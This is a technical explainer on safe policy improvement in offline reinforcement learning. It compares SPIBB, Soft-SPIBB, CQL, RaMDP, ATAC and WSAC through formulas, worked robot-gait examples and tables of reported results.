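predicted gain − (4Vmax/(1−γ)) × √(2·log(2SA·2^S/q)/N)

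where Vmax is the largest absolute value of the return. The predicted gain comes from the transition table estimated from the log. The designer doesn't know it in advance, but it can't be negative, since SPIBB could always keep the baseline. To limit the loss to a chosen amount, the designer can therefore set

N = 32Vmax²·log(2SA·2^S/q)/(loss²·(1−γ)²)

The required count grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, but with the square of 1/loss. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) applied the formula to Wet Chicken, a test problem in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. It has only 25 states and 5 actions, and the baseline's return is about 30. For a tolerated loss of 8 at 95% confidence, the paper obtained a threshold of 1,832,114. The other entries in the next table are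 that figure rescaled with the formula.

| Tolerated loss | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8 million | 1.9 million | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 7.3 million | 7.8 million | 8.4 million |
| 1 | 117 million | 125 million | 135 million |

Scholl and colleagues conclude that SPIBB would return the baseline unless the log had far more than 10 million steps, and they left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees. A log that covered all 125 state-action pairs evenly would need about 230 million steps for every pair to reach the smallest threshold in the table.

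Designers therefore tune N and give up the guarantee. Laroche and colleagues set N to values such as 20 on a grid world with 25 states. For N = 20 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a maximum loss of about 128, although no policy there can earn more than 1. SPIBB was still safe at nearly all the values of N and amounts of logged data they tried.

### The same guarantee from fewer samples

Much of this data requirement comes from the term 2^S, which allows for actions that could lead to any of the S states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot ended up upright and, if not, whether it ended up leaning. Each question has only two possible answers, so its probability is easier to estimate. The questions appear only in the proof, and SPIBB stays the same except for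 a lower threshold.

Their first method replaces the logarithm in the formula with log(8S²A²/q). Their second also uses a beta distribution to calculate the uncertainty of each yes-or-no probability more precisely. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a problem with 4 actions, γ = 0.95, a maximum return of 1, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and 90% confidence.

| States | SPIBB | First method | Second method |
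|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |

The required count now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. Wienhöft and colleagues describe the reduction at around 100 states as a factor of 10, but their formulas give about 5 for the first method and 6 for the second. They acknowledge that over 10 million samples per pair is still infeasible.

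The experiments therefore start from a small SPIBB threshold and find the lower thresholds that permit the same loss. On the grid world, the second method began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB. Both versions had the same formal guarantee, so SPIBB's delay was due only to its looser proof.

### An error budget instead of a threshold

SPIBB either freezes an action's probability or lets it change freely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead gives each state an error budget. Changing an action's probability uses up budget in proportion to the size of the change and the uncertainty about that action. This uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action was tried. If the budget is zero, the new policy is the same as the baseline.

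If the uncertainty is exactly 1/√n and the budget is 0.1, the robot in the leaning posture may shift 48 percentage points of probability from the short step to the sidestep, or 22 points from the short step to the long stride. SPIBB with N = 100 allowed neither shift. In tests on random problems and a simulated helicopter, the soft version had higher average returns than SPIBB and did better in its worst runs.

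However, its safety proof has a gap. The proof assumes that the next action's uncertainty is, on average, less than 1/γ times the current action's. Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which an action leads to one of several end states with equal probability. With two end states, each gets about half the visits, so the uncertainty there is about 1.41 times as large. This breaks the assumption whenever γ exceeds 0.71.

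Scholl and colleagues repaired the guarantee by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions look at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the logged returns. They tested the repaired method on Wet Chicken with a million recorded steps. The baseline return was 29.5 and the best possible return was 43.1. The table gives the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The last column uses an error estimate that accounts for how much returns vary as well as how many there are.

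| Tolerated loss | Confidence | Basic error estimate | Sharper error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 99% | 30.9 | 33.2 |

Halving the tolerated loss reduced improvement more than cutting the permitted chance of error to a tenth of its previous value, as one would also expect from the formula for SPIBB. The sharper estimate increased improvement by more than either change reduced it. All the bounds held in every run, so they may still be stricter than necessary.

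In the same test, DUIPI, a method that lowers each value estimate by a multiple of its estimated standard deviation, reached 38.0. It first improved on the baseline with 100,000 steps at 99% confidence, but needed 500,000 at 99.9%. DUIPI's guarantee is weaker because it relies on approximations and assumes that errors in the values follow a normal distribution.

### Why caution can raise the average return

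So far, caution has only delayed improvement, but with little data it can also raise the average return. Suppose the shuffle earns 0.5 and the log contains a single attempt at each of ten other gaits. Each of those gaits succeeds 40% of the time, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The chance that at least one logged attempt succeeded is 99.4%. If one did, an ordinary learner will estimate that gait's value at 1, switch to it and earn 0.4 on average, while a cautious learner will keep shuffling and earn 0.5.

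If the other gaits succeeded 60% of the time, the ordinary learner would earn 0.6 and the cautious one would still earn 0.5. Caution therefore increases reward when the baseline is better than most alternatives and reduces it when the baseline is worse.

The experiments mostly fit this explanation. On random problems with a poor baseline, Laroche and colleagues found that the ordinary learner averaged a higher return than SPIBB, which was too cautious when the log was small. With a very good baseline, the SPIBB variant had the highest average. Nadjahi and colleagues used similar problems but added a second, easier goal after creating the baseline, so there was more to gain by changing the baseline. There the ordinary learner beat SPIBB on average even with a strong baseline, but it was not safe.

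Caution helped most clearly on the helicopter task, where the learner used a neural network. The baseline came from a DQN agent whose training the researchers had stopped early. Ordinary DQN, trained on the log, had a much lower average return than this baseline. SPIBB beat the baseline's average return with a threshold of just 1, and also beat it in the worst 10% of runs when the threshold reached 8.

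More data doesn't always help an ordinary learner. On the grid world, its average return sometimes fell as the log grew, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that even large logs contained only one or two examples of them.

### Pessimistic value estimates

Another way to be cautious is to lower the value estimates of actions the log doesn't support. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that an offline learner tends to choose actions whose values it overestimates. It can't discover these mistakes by trying the actions, as a learner with access to the robot would.

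Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses the safety critic's penalty with the opposite sign, so it lowers the estimated values of actions the new policy takes more often than the log does. If the learner could set each estimate separately, a penalty with weight ν would reduce the policy's estimated value in a state by

ν × (sum over actions of (new probability)²/(share in the log) − 1)

at each step. This is zero when the new policy matches the log. With a large enough ν, Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated value is at most its true value with high probability. Individual actions can still look better than they are.

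An example with a single choice shows how the penalty keeps a policy close to the data. Suppose a short step earns 0.5, a long stride earns 0.7, and 10% of the actions in the log are long strides. The learner knows both rewards exactly and picks the policy with the highest penalised value.

| Penalty weight ν | Share of long strides | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 28% | 0.56 |
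| 0.1 | 19% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.52 |

The logged policy earns 0.52, so at ν = 1 the learner gains almost nothing. The estimates here are already correct, so the penalty can only do harm. When the estimates come from a log, the penalty has to outweigh an error that shrinks like 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data allows a weight a tenth as large. If the weight stays fixed as the log grows, the learned policy will eventually be too cautious.

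Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often reached final returns two to five times as high as those of earlier offline methods. Many of those methods were also cautious, but they restricted the policy instead of lowering the value estimates. The comparison is therefore better evidence about which type of caution works than about how much is best.

Staying close to the log is also less useful when the log is poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CQL on two simulated walking tasks with mixtures of expert and random data, and CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose. CQL's penalty may have pulled the policy towards random behaviour, but there may also have been fewer expert examples to learn from.

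### How much pessimism is best?

The range of useful penalties can be narrow. RaMDP, a simpler method, subtracts a penalty of κ/√n from the reward of an action with n recorded tries. On the grid world of Laroche and colleagues, RaMDP behaved like an ordinary learner when κ was at most 0.002 and worked very well at 0.003. At 0.004 or more, its policy did not head for the goal, because the well-sampled squares in the middle of the grid carried the smallest penalties. The best κ also differs between problems. Scholl and colleagues chose 0.05 for random problems and 2 for Wet Chicken.

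*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) made this choice less risky by measuring pessimism relative to the policy that produced the data. Its method, ATAC, trains a critic to rate the new policy as low as possible relative to the data policy while roughly fitting the recorded rewards and transitions. The new policy then maximises its advantage according to that critic.

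The data policy has zero advantage over itself under any critic. The learner can always choose the data policy, so the best worst-case advantage is at least zero, and the chosen policy should be no worse than the data policy. This holds for any weight on the critic's agreement with the data. At a weight of zero, ATAC ignores rewards and imitates the data policy, and a larger weight makes it less pessimistic.

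With a log of n samples, the guarantee requires a weight that grows more slowly than n. Cheng and colleagues set the weight in proportion to n^(2/3) to compete with the best policy the data covers. The guaranteed bound on the gap to that policy then shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so reducing the bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data.

In one test with a simulated hopping robot, ATAC beat the data policy at weights from 0.01 to 10. A version with absolute pessimism, which minimises the policy's own estimated value instead of its advantage over the data policy, did so only over a narrow range of weights. The next table compares final scores, with the weight tuned separately for each method and dataset.

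| Dataset | Data policy | ATAC | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed early training data | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert data | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human data | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

In the last row, both methods did much worse than the data policy. On the other human datasets, and on those that mixed in imitations of human behaviour, neither ATAC nor any other offline method in the comparison improved on the data policy. The guarantee requires that the networks can represent the policies that produced the data, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that theirs couldn't for these datasets.

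*Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to problems with a separate cost. Its method, WSAC, trains one critic to underestimate reward and another to overestimate cost, both relative to a reference policy. It penalises the new policy only when its cost exceeds the reference policy's. With enough data, and for a wide range of pessimism settings, the new policy's reward is at least about as high as the data policy's, and its cost is at most slightly higher. The guarantee therefore allows the new policy to break the cost limit if the data policy does.

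WSAC was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on all four simulated tasks. Its average reward was 0.41, while the highest average was 0.52, achieved by a method that exceeded the limit on three tasks. WSAC's average cost was only about half the limit, so a less cautious version might have received more reward without exceeding it. On one task, imitating the data also stayed within the limit and achieved a reward of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for WSAC.

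### When the robot starts learning again

A policy trained offline is often only a starting point, and the caution that protected it can delay later improvement. Suppose the robot scores a long stride at its average recorded reward minus a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of long strides recorded. The average is 0.7 and a short step has a known value of 0.5, so the long stride scores higher only once n exceeds 25. If the log contains 10 long strides and the robot tries another in 5% of its new episodes, this takes about 320 episodes. With double the penalty, n must exceed 100, which takes about 1,820 episodes. Without a penalty, the robot would have used the long stride from the start.

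The delay can be permanent if the robot never explores. SPIBB avoids this because it keeps taking rarely tried actions as often as the baseline does. In the earlier table with N = 100, the robot would pass the threshold for the upright sidestep after about 1,000 more visits to that posture. The SPIBB variant may cut a rarely tried action's probability to zero after a few unlucky tries and then never collect the data to correct the mistake. Laroche and colleagues therefore suggest that the variant's advantage may not hold when the learner collects new data between updates.

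ATAC lets a designer reduce caution gradually. Cheng and colleagues propose starting with a weight of zero, at which the method imitates the policy that collected the data, then raising the weight and testing each new policy on the real system. If the guarantee holds, none of these policies should do much worse than the one already in use.
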